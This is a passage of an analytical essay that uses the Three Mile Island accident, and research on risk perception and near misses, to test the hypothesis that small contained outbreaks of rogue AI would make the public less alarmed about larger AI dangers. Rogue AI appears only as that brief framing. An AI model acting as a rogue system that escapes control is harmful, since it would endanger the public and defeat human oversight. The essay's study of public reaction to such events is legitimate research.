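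Construction times provide some of the better evidence that the accident mattered, though Koomey and Hultman call it suggestive rather than conclusive. The minimum construction time was about five years for plants started between 1966 and 1972, rose sharply for those started in 1973, peaked for those started in 1974, and then fell. A steady upward trend would have made the latest plants the slowest. Koomey and Hultman suggest that plants started in 1973 and 1974 were far enough along in 1979 and 1980 for new rules to require a lot of rework, while later plants were easier to change. Utilities may also have canceled many of the slowest late plants, which would make the remaining ones look faster.

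The most expensive reactors in the group cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, but St. Lucie 2 in Florida cost about $3,100 and took six years to build. It had to meet the same federal requirements, so it was still possible to build a reactor at a reasonable price after the accident. Management, design and the stage a project had reached in 1979 evidently had a large effect on cost.

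Evidence from other countries is mixed. Construction costs also rose in France, Canada and West Germany, which had no comparable accident, but they rose less than in the United States. France built a series of similar reactors in the late 1970s and early 1980s, most of them in 65 to 90 months. But France also had one national utility and far fewer competing designs, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference was due to Three Mile Island.

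### How much of the decline the accident explains

The accident did not cause the collapse in orders between 1973 and 1978, but it may have caused a fair number of the later cancellations. Before it, utilities had mostly canceled reactors they had not begun to build. Federal totals suggest that at most about five of the 59 orders canceled by the end of 1979 had construction permits. At least 37 of the 65 canceled later had them. Hultman and Koomey's 40 percent figure counts all these reactors equally, so it understates how much more the industry lost after the accident. But projects advance over time, so later cancellations would have involved more advanced plants even without the accident.

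Comparing cancellation rates before and after the accident gives a rough idea of its effect. At the end of 1973, utilities had 162 reactors on order or under construction. Over the next five years they ordered 41 more and canceled 46, or 23 percent of the combined total. At the end of 1978 they had 125 left, and over the next five years they canceled 54, or 43 percent. At the earlier rate, they would have canceled about 28. The difference of 26 reactors is about a fifth of all the orders that American utilities ever canceled.

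The figure of 26 probably overstates the accident's effect before 1984. Interest rates peaked in the same years, and utilities had been waiting since 1974 for demand to recover, so some would have cancelled plants anyway. But the figure leaves out the 17 cancellations after 1983, and the accident may have contributed to some of those by delaying plants and raising their cost.

Nobody can know how many reactors utilities would have ordered without the accident. They had so much spare capacity through 1984 that few would have wanted a new one before then. The accident could have mattered more later in the decade. When GAO reviewed the industry about ten years after Three Mile Island, it cited higher costs and strong public opposition as reasons against ordering a new plant. The accident had contributed to both, but so had a decade of overruns and the Chernobyl disaster.

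## Why would a small accident alarm people instead of reassuring them?

Utilities had mostly stopped ordering reactors by 1979, so the accident's clearer effects were on public opinion and regulation. Even these seem surprising, since the accident probably killed nobody and the containment building held. Americans could have concluded that reactors were safer than critics claimed. Psychologists have found reasons why a contained accident alarms people and reasons why it reassures them, and these seem to apply under different conditions.

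### Two opposite predictions

The inoculation hypothesis is that after small, contained outbreaks of rogue AI, the public would be less alarmed about larger AI dangers than if those outbreaks had never happened. The name likens an outbreak to a vaccine, a weak exposure that weakens the response to a stronger one.

A small accident could reassure people in several ways. People who watch engineers shut down a rogue system may infer that engineers can shut down the next one. People who had heard predictions of catastrophe may compare them with the modest damage and discount later warnings. Rogue AI may also stop seeming mysterious and come to seem like a familiar nuisance, as computer viruses do. Repeated outbreaks may dull concern as they become less novel, though the other mechanisms could work after a single outbreak.

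People may conclude from a small accident that the danger is real and that experts misjudged it. A federal study led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, estimated in 1975 that a reactor's core had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting each year. At that rate, the 69 reactors licensed at the end of 1979 would have one core melt in about 290 years. Commercial nuclear power was roughly two decades old when half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island. One accident cannot prove such an estimate wrong, but it gives people a reason to doubt it.

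A small accident can both alarm and reassure the same person. The chance of a disaster is the chance that the technology fails badly, multiplied by the chance that a bad failure escapes control. A contained accident makes failure seem more likely and escape seem less likely, so whether a disaster seems more likely overall depends on which estimate changes more.

Suppose a woman believes that bad failures happen once every 100 years. She doesn't know how well containment works, so she assumes half of them would escape it, and expects a disaster every 200 years. Then a failure happens and containment holds. She now thinks failures probably happen every ten years. She can estimate the chance of escape with Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from very few cases. It gives a chance of 1 in *k* + 2 after *k* contained failures and no escapes, so her estimate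 falls from one in two to one in three. She now expects a disaster every 30 years, almost seven times as often as before, because her estimate of how often failures happen rose by much more than her estimate of the chance of escape fell.

If failures keep occurring every ten years and are always contained, she learns nothing new about how often they happen, but her estimate of the chance that one escapes keeps falling. After ten contained failures she expects a disaster every 120 years, and after eighteen she is back to the 200 years she started with. If she had known from the start that failures come every ten years, the first contained one would have reassured her, because she would have gone from expecting a disaster every 20 years to expecting one every 30.

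The numbers are invented, and few people reason this carefully. But the example shows why a first accident can alarm people when later ones reassure them, and why their reaction depends so much on how often they thought beforehand that the technology failed.

### The problem with counting deaths

A simple way to measure how much an accident matters to society is by its death toll. Several analysts proposed formulas of the form

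cost = *k* × *N*^α

where *N* is the number of people the accident kills, *k* sets the units, and α (alpha) determines how much extra weight large accidents receive. If α is 1, every death counts the same. Many people think one accident that kills 100 is worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each, which requires an α above 1. With α = 2, the single large accident costs 10,000 units and the 100 small ones cost 100 units between them.

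At Three Mile Island *N* was zero, and zero raised to any positive power is zero, so on this model the accident did society no harm. If we add the one delayed cancer death that official reports allowed for, the accident matters exactly as much as a car crash that killed one person, because one raised to any power is one. Even 30 delayed deaths, the number implied by the highest estimate of the collective dose, would put it far below the airliner crash in Chicago two months later, which killed 273 people.

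In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff rejected all of these formulas, whatever the value of α, because no function of deaths alone can include what an accident implies about the future. An accident that does little direct harm can have enormous consequences if it makes people think that further accidents are more likely or would be worse. Slovic and his colleagues proposed that analysts model those consequences directly.

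Part of the public response to Three Mile Island was a reasonable inference from new information. The accident revealed that operators could misread a stuck valve for more than two hours, which was worth knowing whether or not anyone died. Someone could still defend the formula as a guide to what society ought to care about, and argue that the accident was minor and the country overreacted. That argument has some merit, because a regulator that treats public fear like any other harm may spend money preventing frightening accidents when the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

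### Dread, unfamiliarity and signal value

*Perception of Risk* (1987) describes surveys that Slovic and his colleagues used to study what made some hazards frightening. People rated dozens of hazards on characteristics such as how new they were and whether a person exposed to them had any control. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so a statistical technique called factor analysis could reduce most of the characteristics to two broad dimensions.

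Slovic called one of the dimensions dread risk. Hazards score high on it if people see them as uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic, and if their risks seem to fall unfairly on some people while others benefit. The other dimension is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science, or slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

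In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth. The students and League members gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year, but they thought a bad year could be catastrophic. They answered before the accident, so Three Mile Island did not create that image of nuclear power, though it may have made the image more believable. The respondents were not a representative sample of the country, where most people thought nuclear plants were at least somewhat safe.

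Dread and unfamiliarity also influence an accident's signal value, Slovic's term for how much it appears to reveal about the chance of worse accidents, regardless of the harm it did. When people rated how much an accident with each of the 30 hazards would serve as a warning to society, hazards that were both dreaded and unfamiliar tended to rate highest. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, contrast a train wreck with a small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory. A wreck can kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because everyone knows that trains crash and roughly why. The small accident can cause great concern if people take it to mean that nobody properly understands or controls the hazard.

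Some events with high signal value do no physical harm. Kasperson and colleagues' examples include a regulator who resigns for reasons of conscience, which suggests that managers are hiding something, and a scientific dispute over a health study, which suggests that the experts do not understand the hazard.

The polls after Three Mile Island only partly support this theory. The share of Americans who considered reactors unsafe hardly rose, yet many people thought a much worse accident was likely. Both answers make sense if people believed that a typical plant was fairly safe but that one of the about 70 plants running would eventually fail badly.

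### Why alarm spreads and trust is slow to return

Most Americans learned about the accident from other people. Media, institutions and groups enlarge or shrink the public response to an event, a process Kasperson and colleagues call the social amplification of risk. Scientists, agencies, reporters, campaigners and friends each choose which information to pass on and add an interpretation. People then act on what they have heard, and others react to the effects of those actions, such as lost sales or new regulations.

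Kasperson and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's recall of 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French producers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption fell by more than 25 percent, including consumption of their cheese. The response to an accident can also increase the physical danger. They report that after Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and startup are among the riskiest phases of operation.

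Kasperson and colleagues identify four features of information that tend to amplify a risk: how much of it there is, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what symbols it calls to mind. The information about Three Mile Island had all four, and it included conflicting official statements and a report that a hydrogen bubble might explode. The volume of coverage may explain why it did not calm people, even though it was more often reassuring than alarming. Kasperson and colleagues doubt that reassuring claims can cancel out frightening ones, and they cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

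The theory can accommodate any outcome, which is a serious weakness. If the public ignores a hazard, as many people ignored smoking and indoor radon, that counts as attenuation, and if it panics, that counts as amplification. Kasperson and colleagues call their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and leave open whether it will ever predict particular responses. For now it is mainly a list of things to look for. Because its creators drew up the list with Three Mile Island in mind, its fit with that accident adds little support.

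Slovic's *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) describes a study in which 103 college students read 45 invented news items about the management of a nuclear plant in their community and rated how strongly each would affect their trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some items were meant to increase trust, such as a year with no reported safety problems, and others to reduce it, such as officials covering up a potential problem. Bad news had much more effect than good news. Almost the only item that increased trust substantially was a board of local citizens with legal power to close the plant.

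Slovic suggests several reasons for this asymmetry. Bad news is usually a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, while good news is often an uneventful day. People also tend to find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Distrust also persists because people who distrust a company avoid it or disbelieve what it tells them, and so never have the experiences that might change their minds.

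If the asymmetry is general, a contained accident is a poor way to build confidence, since people will give more weight to the failure than to the containment. But it may not be general, because the students were judging a nuclear plant, which many people already distrusted, and predicting their own reactions to imaginary news. During the real crisis, Harold Denton won people's trust within days. Slovic's prediction fits that less well than it fits the case of Met Ed, which never regained the public's trust.

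### Near misses that reassure

The best evidence that a small accident can reassure people comes from experiments on near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but did not. In Dillon and Tinsley (2008), *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, students and NASA staff assessed a fictional manager whose space mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. Dillon and Tinsley argue that because people classify near misses as successes, they feel safer afterwards, even when the calculated risk is the same.

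Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, tested whether this feeling changes what people do. ASIS's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes the first of their two experiments. About 100 MBA students and other people with an interest in risk imagined they had just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area and had to decide whether to buy flood insurance. One group learned nothing about past near misses, another learned of a near miss the year before, and a third learned of near misses in each of the past three seasons.

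People who knew about near misses bought less insurance, and some bought none, according to Newswise's research summary, *Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*. In one experiment, people who had escaped an earlier hurricane by chance were less willing to evacuate before the next one. Specialists in risk and natural disasters made the same mistake as the public.

The experiments most relevant to the inoculation hypothesis compare two ways of seeing the same near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. When people saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, they underestimated the danger and took more risks. This effect disappeared when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened,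 and they took more precautions. Dillon calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses, respectively, in *Close encounters*, an article for disaster planners. People are more likely to see a near miss as vulnerable when they are given details of the harm it nearly caused.

People who hear about a vulnerable near miss take more precautions than people who hear about a resilient one, but *Interpreting Near Misses* (Sandman, 2014) points out that they are only about as likely to protect themselves as people who hear about no near miss at all. A frightening account of a near miss therefore seems to prevent false reassurance without adding alarm. If the hurricane experiments fully explained how people react to near misses, Three Mile Island would have either reassured people or left their opinions unchanged.

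The experiments differ from the accident in three important ways. First, the participants already knew that hurricanes happen and had information about the risk of the next one, so a near miss could not teach them whether the hazard was real. It could only make the consequences seem milder. Dillon thinks that near misses change how bad people expect an event to be, but not how likely they think it is. Second, nobody had promised the participants that hurricanes would not come, so a storm could not prove an expert wrong. Third, insurance and evacuation take money and effort, which makes a reassuring interpretation attractive, while telling a pollster that the government should make reactors safer takes very little effort.

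Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. South Carolinians evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, but it struck North Carolina instead. According to a study that Dillon cites, the unnecessary evacuation had only a minor influence on whether they left before Hurricane Fran later that year. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a paper on farm injuries, reports that near misses made farmers more cautious in some studies and less cautious in others.

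Flood insurance purchases show how people react to nearby disasters. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that more Americans buy flood insurance the year after a large local flood, and that the number then steadily declines to its earlier level. In communities that did not flood but shared a television market with ones that did, purchases rose by a third as much. On average, a nearby disaster that spared these residents made them more cautious. But the television pictures showed a disaster that had really happened to other people, and a well-contained accident might not produce such pictures.

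### When each prediction should hold

The two bodies of research suggest conditions that should push the public one way or the other.

| Condition | Reassurance is likelier | Alarm is likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier beliefs about failures | People already knew they were common | People thought they were rare or impossible |
| What prevented a disaster | A safeguard visibly worked as planned | Luck, or a cause that experts cannot agree on |
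| The hazard | Familiar, with known limits to the damage | Dreaded and unfamiliar |
| Official statements | Consistent, and later proved right | Contradictory, or later proved wrong |
| When people hear of it | After it is over | While it could still get worse |
| Earlier events | Many, all contained | None that people remember |

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Experiments support the claim that people's reactions depend on what prevented the disaster, at least for hurricanes and similar hazards. The evidence on dread and official statements comes mostly from surveys, and the importance of earlier beliefs is largely inferred from probability. The evidence on how people react when they hear of an event while it is still unfolding comes mainly from Three Mile Island itself, so that condition cannot independently explain the reaction there.

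An accident can also be either reassuring or alarming, depending on how people interpret it. At Three Mile Island the containment building worked as planned, which should have reassured people, but they dreaded the hazard, officials contradicted one another and the outcome stayed uncertain for days. *Resilience vs. vulnerability* (Jung, 2021), a study of radiation clinics, notes that every near miss shows both that staff avoided a failure and that they nearly had one. Which of these the public remembers may depend on who explains the event first and whom people believe.

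### One accident and a series

Sandman, a risk communication consultant, explains why a series of near misses can alarm some people and reassure others. A safety engineer may know from experience that a certain proportion of near misses end in accidents, so she takes more near misses as a sign of more danger. Most people do not know the proportion, so they take every near miss without an accident as evidence that accidents are rare. Sandman thinks this inference is reasonable, but Dillon and her colleagues call it an error because in their examples only chance prevented the disaster.

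Outsiders often cannot tell which view is right. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a month of tracking data from four airports. No aircraft collided on the taxiways, but some came within three seconds of colliding. This happened five times in 16,433 encounters at Memphis and eight times in 148,883 at New York's Kennedy airport, so the rate at Memphis was almost six times higher. For another pair of airports, the researchers ask whether more close calls mean greater danger or more skill at handling aircraft close together.

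Repetition clearly can dull concern inside organizations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, which Literary Hub's *How We Prepare for the Worst Case Scenario or Fail To* describes as unacceptable practices gradually becoming acceptable because no catastrophe follows. Vaughan was studying the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after hot gas leaked through a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damage to the seals in such joints after earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as tolerable. In March 2000, a Southwest Airlines jet ran off a short runway at Burbank, California, after a steep, fast approach of a kind that pilots had previously flown without an accident.

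According to Georgetown University, a study of American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they improved after near misses of a recognized type that had already caused accidents, but could overlook the rest. The nuclear industry made the same mistake when it ignored the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977. An unfamiliar failure seems to alarm people only when it gets public attention. That could reconcile these cases with the theory of signal value, since the airlines and reactor companies ignored unfamiliar events when they had no disaster to explain and no reporters asking questions.

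Repetition is less certain to have the same effect on the public. Pilots and engineers see hundreds of near misses, while most people hear of very few and forget many of those. Gallagher's results fit a model in which people learn from floods and then forget them, so a flood after a long quiet period is partly news to them again. A series of contained accidents will also reassure people only if it stays within what they expect. If the accidents become more frequent or come closer to disaster, each one is new evidence that the technology is getting worse.

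### What a single counterexample can refute

If the inoculation hypothesis means that contained accidents always reassure people, one clear exception refutes it, and Three Mile Island is a strong candidate. The accident also refutes the assumption that people must see deaths before they become alarmed. Neither conclusion requires nuclear power and AI to be alike in other ways, as long as the claim is about contained accidents in general. Someone who limits the claim to AI can reply that reactors are different, but must then identify a difference that matters.

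Three Mile Island does not disprove the claim that contained accidents usually reassure people, since it is only one case. Nor does it disprove a claim about how people would react after a tenth accident, because Americans had only one accident of this kind to react to. The polls also don't test the hypothesis directly, because they compare opinion before and after 1979, whereas the hypothesis compares opinion after an accident with what it would have been without the accident.

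The way people choose examples also makes it harder to tell how the public usually reacts to a contained accident. Sandman notes that investigators search for earlier near misses after a serious accident, while nobody catalogs the near misses that led to nothing. Examples of contained accidents are biased in a similar way. Those that frightened the country become famous, while those that reassured people or went unnoticed drop out of the discussion. To find out what usually happens, researchers would have to choose contained accidents without knowing how the public reacted, and include ones that hardly anyone remembers.

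## Why did this accident alarm the country when earlier ones had not?

Several American reactors had accidents before 1979, and most of the country barely noticed. One killed three men, and another melted part of a reactor's fuel about 30 miles from Detroit. They show that a contained accident can pass without much alarm, though this doesn't mean they made people calmer. Comparing them with Three Mile Island and a later scare in Ohio helps narrow down which features of the 1979 accident mattered.

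### Five accidents that caused little alarm

SL-1, a small prototype military reactor at a federal test site in the Idaho desert, exploded on January 3, 1961, and killed its crew of three. One of them is buried at Arlington National Cemetery in a lead-lined casket that keeps radiation from leaking out of his remains (Willyard, 2012, *Three men die in nuclear reactor meltdown*). Because the site was remote, the crew and their rescuers were in the most danger, and the public learned about the accident from the newspapers. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath*, a chapter of the site's history, the papers followed the story for about two weeks and mostly treated it as a regrettable mishap, to be expected with a new technology.

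Fermi 1 was a Detroit Edison reactor at Monroe, Michigan. On October 5, 1966, a loose piece of metal inside the vessel caused some of the fuel to melt. Later inspections found that no radioactivity had escaped, and nobody was hurt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *50 years after ‘we almost lost Detroit’* (2016). Many people learned of the accident only in 1975, when John G. Fuller published his book about it, *We Almost Lost Detroit*.

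On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the foam around some electrical cables while checking for air leaks with a lit candle. The fire burned for about seven and a half hours and disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems and many of another's. The NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013) says that only creative action by the operators prevented damage to the reactor. People living near the plant would have been at risk if the operators had failed, but most Americans who heard about the fire did so after it was out.

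The last two cases come from Davis-Besse in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open in 1977 and workers found a badly corroded reactor head in 2002. The stuck valve meant little to anyone outside the industry until investigators of the 1979 accident drew attention to it. If the corroded head had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, but the reactor was already shut down when the public heard about the corrosion.

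Pollsters covered these accidents less closely than Three Mile Island, so estimating their effect on public opinion is partly guesswork. The limited evidence suggests the effect was small. In October 1963, less than three years after SL-1, a trade journal quoted by Walker predicted that public acceptance of nuclear power would not be a significant problem. In August 1975, five months after the Browns Ferry fire, a Harris poll found 63 percent of Americans in favor of expanding nuclear power and 19 percent against.

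Southeast Idaho comes closest to what the inoculation hypothesis predicts. Its residents had already lived near a partial meltdown, a runaway power surge in 1958 and an uncontrolled chain reaction in 1959, all at the same site as SL-1. Idaho National Laboratory quotes an editor who was reassured that people in the nearest towns were sleeping soundly. This could mean that a series of contained accidents had made a fatal one easier to accept. But this is only one editor's impression, and people had another reason to stay calm. The *Idaho Daily Statesman* told its readers that the time and place of the accident had ruled out a much worse disaster. The Three Mile Island reactor was large and ten miles from a state capital, so no one could offer the same reassurance there.

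The Browns Ferry fire changed regulation without frightening the country. The NRC was about two months old at the time, and it later wrote sweeping rules on how plants must prevent, detect and put out fires. A regulator can therefore act on an accident even when the public is not alarmed.

### Which features set Three Mile Island apart

Eight features could plausibly explain why Three Mile Island caused more alarm than earlier accidents. Some of the entries below are judgments, especially where few records of public statements survive.

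| Feature | SL-1, 1961 | Fermi 1, 1966 | Browns Ferry, 1975 | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Davis-Besse, 2002 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths at the time | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel melted | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Days of danger that the public knew was unresolved | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Advice to evacuate | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Officials contradicting one another in public during the event | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
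| Live national coverage | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Organized national opposition | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A familiar story about such accidents | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Deaths and melted fuel each occurred in accidents that caused little alarm, so neither is enough to cause alarm by itself. The same is true of organized opposition, which had become a national movement by the time of the Browns Ferry fire, and of a familiar story, since by 2002 Americans could compare Davis-Besse with Three Mile Island. Deaths were not necessary either, because Three Mile Island caused alarm without them.

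Of the six accidents, only Three Mile Island had days of unresolved danger, advice to evacuate, conflicting official statements and live coverage. Because these four features occurred together, comparing the accidents cannot show which mattered most. They also helped to cause one another. The danger lasted long enough for television crews to arrive and for officials to give different accounts of it, and officials advised some people to leave because they could not tell how it would end. In the other five cases, most people heard about the accident after its outcome was known, when there was no reason to evacuate and much less for officials to disagree about.

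Three Mile Island may instead have caused the most alarm simply because it was the worst accident. About half the core of a large commercial reactor near a city melted, and none of the other accidents came close to that. But nobody knew in 1979 how much fuel had melted, so the damage can have frightened people only through what they could see and hear, mainly the long struggle to bring the reactor under control. A reactor damaged just as badly but made safe within an hour would better test whether severity alone causes alarm, and there has never been one.

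The cases are also a biased sample, since writers often bring up accidents such as SL-1 and Fermi 1 because they caused so little alarm. That exaggerates the contrast and leaves out accidents that caused moderate alarm. With only one frightening accident in the group, there is no way to tell whether the country would still have been alarmed if, say, nobody had advised an evacuation.

Fermi 1's reputation changed long after its 1966 accident, which hints at the role of organized opposition and familiar stories. On April 12, 1979, two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island began, someone at the University of Michigan (1979) wrote to an NRC commissioner to ask whether an insiders' report existed on what had really happened at Fermi 1. The letter mentions Fuller's book and leaflets from local antinuclear groups, which claimed that the reactor had been extremely hazardous for many months.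 Thirteen years after the accident, people now had a frightening account of it, activists distributing that account, and a new accident that made it seem believable. One letter cannot show how common such worries were, but an accident that caused little alarm at first can start to cause it later in this way.

### *The China Syndrome*

*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a nuclear plant, opened in more than six hundred American theaters on March 16, 1979, twelve days before the accident. In the film, a television reporter played by Jane Fonda witnesses a near accident at a California plant, and the utility dismisses it as a routine malfunction. A supervisor discovers shoddy construction, takes over the control room to expose it, and dies when the company sends in armed police. The title comes from an engineers' joke that a molten core would sink through the plant's floor and keep going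 towards China.

The film closely resembled the real accident. Like the utility in the film, Met Ed began by describing a routine event, and a physicist in the film warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania permanently uninhabitable. Bowdoin College's *TMI in Media*, which summarizes several histories of the coverage, says that reporters sent to Middletown saw the film nearby to get an "inside view" of the disaster. *Time* and *Newsweek* both compared the accident with the film. An executive at the Atomic Industrial Forum, the nuclear industry's trade group, joked bitterly that Jane Fonda had produced the whole thing.

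These stories are good evidence that the film influenced how journalists described the accident, but weaker evidence that it frightened the public. Columbia Pictures reported within two weeks that the film had earned more than any of its earlier releases outside a holiday period, but only a minority of Americans can have seen it in twelve days. None of the polls taken that spring seems to have separated people who had seen the film from people who had not. Bowdoin College says that the press projected the fictional company's malice onto Met Ed, whose real failings were milder. That may be so, but Met Ed had lost the state government's confidence by the first afternoon for reasons unrelated to the film.

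The film was also partly a product of existing fears. In 1976, three engineers had resigned from General Electric's nuclear division and called nuclear power "a technological monster". One of them was Gregory Minor, and according to Walker's summary of the plot, the engineer who tells the reporter she is lucky to be alive is called Greg Minor. The film turned arguments that critics of nuclear power had made for years into a story anyone could follow. Without it, reporters would still have had the arguments, and some would probably have dramatized them in their own way.

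### The share of the news

According to Bowdoin College, the sociologist Allan Mazur found that the Three Mile Island accident took up nearly 40 percent of the evening news in its first week. SL-1 got plenty of attention too. According to Idaho National Laboratory, officials collected 154 press clippings about it from around the country. But those articles described an explosion that was over, while in 1979 viewers watched each evening to find out whether the reactor had become more dangerous since the day before.

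News coverage was grave from the start. On the first evening, CBS told viewers that a government official had called the breakdown probably the worst reactor accident to date. It also quoted a nuclear safety group's claim that radiation inside the plant was so strong that it could be measured a mile away, through a thick concrete wall. *It was the first step in a nuclear nightmare*, a page by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, says the claim was wrong but matched the NRC's own explanation of the radiation found off the site. The NRC wanted to avoid the words "accident" and "release", but the explanation it gave instead was more frightening. Mazur likewise traced most of the factual errors in the coverage to government and company sources.

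Mazur pointed out that Middletown was also easy for reporters to reach, unlike a test site in the Idaho desert. Reporters could not see the damage inside the reactor, however, and few of them knew much about nuclear power. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* argues that they relied on two interpretations that were already common, one about companies and officials who escape accountability and the other about technology that runs out of control. *Time* put a picture of the plant on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". Reporters then looked for more examples of faulty construction and bad management at other plants, so the accident affected news about nuclear power well after the reactor was safe.

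Mazur's broader theory, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994), was that opposition to risky technologies "rises and falls with the volume of reporting", regardless of its content. This theory fits the second drop in support in the autumn of 1979, when the Kemeny Commission put the accident back in the headlines.

But coverage and opposition could rise and fall together for other reasons. Editors give more space to subjects that already worry their audience, and a serious accident increases both coverage and worry. The theory also doesn't easily explain the early 1980s, when support for new plants fell much further than it had in 1979 without a comparable accident in the news. The safest conclusion is that heavy coverage made the accident matter to people far from Pennsylvania. The same newspaper article quotes the journalist Henry Fairlie, who wrote that Three Mile Island had become "an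 emblem of catastrophe" although there had been no disaster. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, so the article goes too far when it attributes the near paralysis of nuclear power largely to scare coverage.

### A movement and a distrusted regulator

The country was not yet arguing about nuclear power when the SL-1 and Fermi 1 accidents happened. In a February 1956 poll, 69 percent of Americans said they would have no fear of a nuclear plant in their community. In 1960, 64 percent agreed that atomic power should be used to produce electricity, and 6 percent disagreed. Residents fought plans for a few plants in New York and California in the early 1960s, but they objected more to the sites, which were near crowded areas or earthquake faults, than to the technology.

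Walker traces the national movement to a series of disputes that each left some of the public more doubtful. Fallout from bomb tests had made people afraid of low doses of radiation by the early 1960s. Later in the decade, critics attacked nuclear plants for discharging hot water into rivers and lakes, and several scientists claimed that routine emissions would cause tens of thousands of cancer deaths a year. Most radiation specialists thought the cancer claim was greatly exaggerated, but people who could not judge the science saw only that experts disagreed.

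The most important dispute for Three Mile Island began in 1971, when the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a small group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned whether emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown. Its leaders thought the press was ignoring them, so in 1972 they recruited Ralph Nader, a consumer advocate famous for his campaign for safer cars. Nader told a national television audience that the risks were too catastrophic to justify the benefit. In 1974, 750 people came to an antinuclear conference he organized. By one estimate, print coverage of nuclear power grew by 400 percent between 1972 and 1976.

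The antinuclear movement was vocal, but most Americans did not share its views. Californians rejected limits on nuclear power by two to one in June 1976, and voters in six other states turned down similar proposals that November. In May 1977, about 2,000 people demonstrated against the planned Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, and police arrested more than 1,400 of them for trespassing.

Distrust of the government's role grew alongside the movement. Since 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had been responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. Critics said no agency could do both honestly. In October 1971, the *Washington Post* described public confidence in the AEC's commitment to safety as being at a low ebb. Congress abolished the agency in 1974 and gave its safety work to the new NRC, but some critics complained that the same people were still in charge. By the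 time Met Ed and the NRC contradicted each other in 1979, the public had been hearing for years that neither the industry nor its regulators could be trusted.

By the time of the accident, reporters knew whom to call for a critical opinion, and the UCS had spent eight years warning about the kind of accident that now seemed to be happening. The old fear of the bomb also extended to nuclear plants. In a 1975 Harris poll, 39 percent of Americans believed that a failure at a nuclear plant could cause a massive nuclear explosion, which is physically impossible. A report that a hydrogen bubble might explode would have sounded much worse to those people than to an engineer.

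Even so, the movement and the distrust already existed when Browns Ferry burned, and neither turned the fire into a national crisis. They probably made the public quicker to fear the worst once it was paying attention to an accident. Three Mile Island got that attention because the danger was visible for days.

### The same accident seen from abroad

People in other countries watched the same accident on their own news, and no one in Europe received a dose of radiation from it or had to decide whether to leave home. Any difference in how Swedes and French people reacted must therefore come from their own countries or from how the news reached them.

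Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, collected polls from before and after the accident in five other countries. Opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden, hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France. The questions and the time between surveys varied, so only the large differences mean much.

After the accident, 45 percent of French people wanted to continue their country's nuclear program and 37 percent opposed it, a slightly better result for the program than before. Opposition had been falling in France since 1977, and the accident did not reverse that. Ignorance does not explain this result, since 97 percent had heard of the accident, 76 percent thought it serious or catastrophic, and only 13 percent agreed that France was immune to such an accident. Dorothy Nelkin, a sociologist at Cornell University, reports in Resources'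 *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* that most French people also thought the government would not tell the public the truth about one.

The French polls are hard to reconcile with simple explanations of the American reaction. The French public knew about the accident, thought it was serious, expected that one could happen at home and distrusted official information, but did not turn against reactors. The lack of a protest movement does not explain this either. Tompkins, in *Towards a ‘Europe of Struggles’?*, describes opposition in the late 1970s as perhaps most visible in West Germany and France, the two European countries in the comparison where the accident did not increase it.

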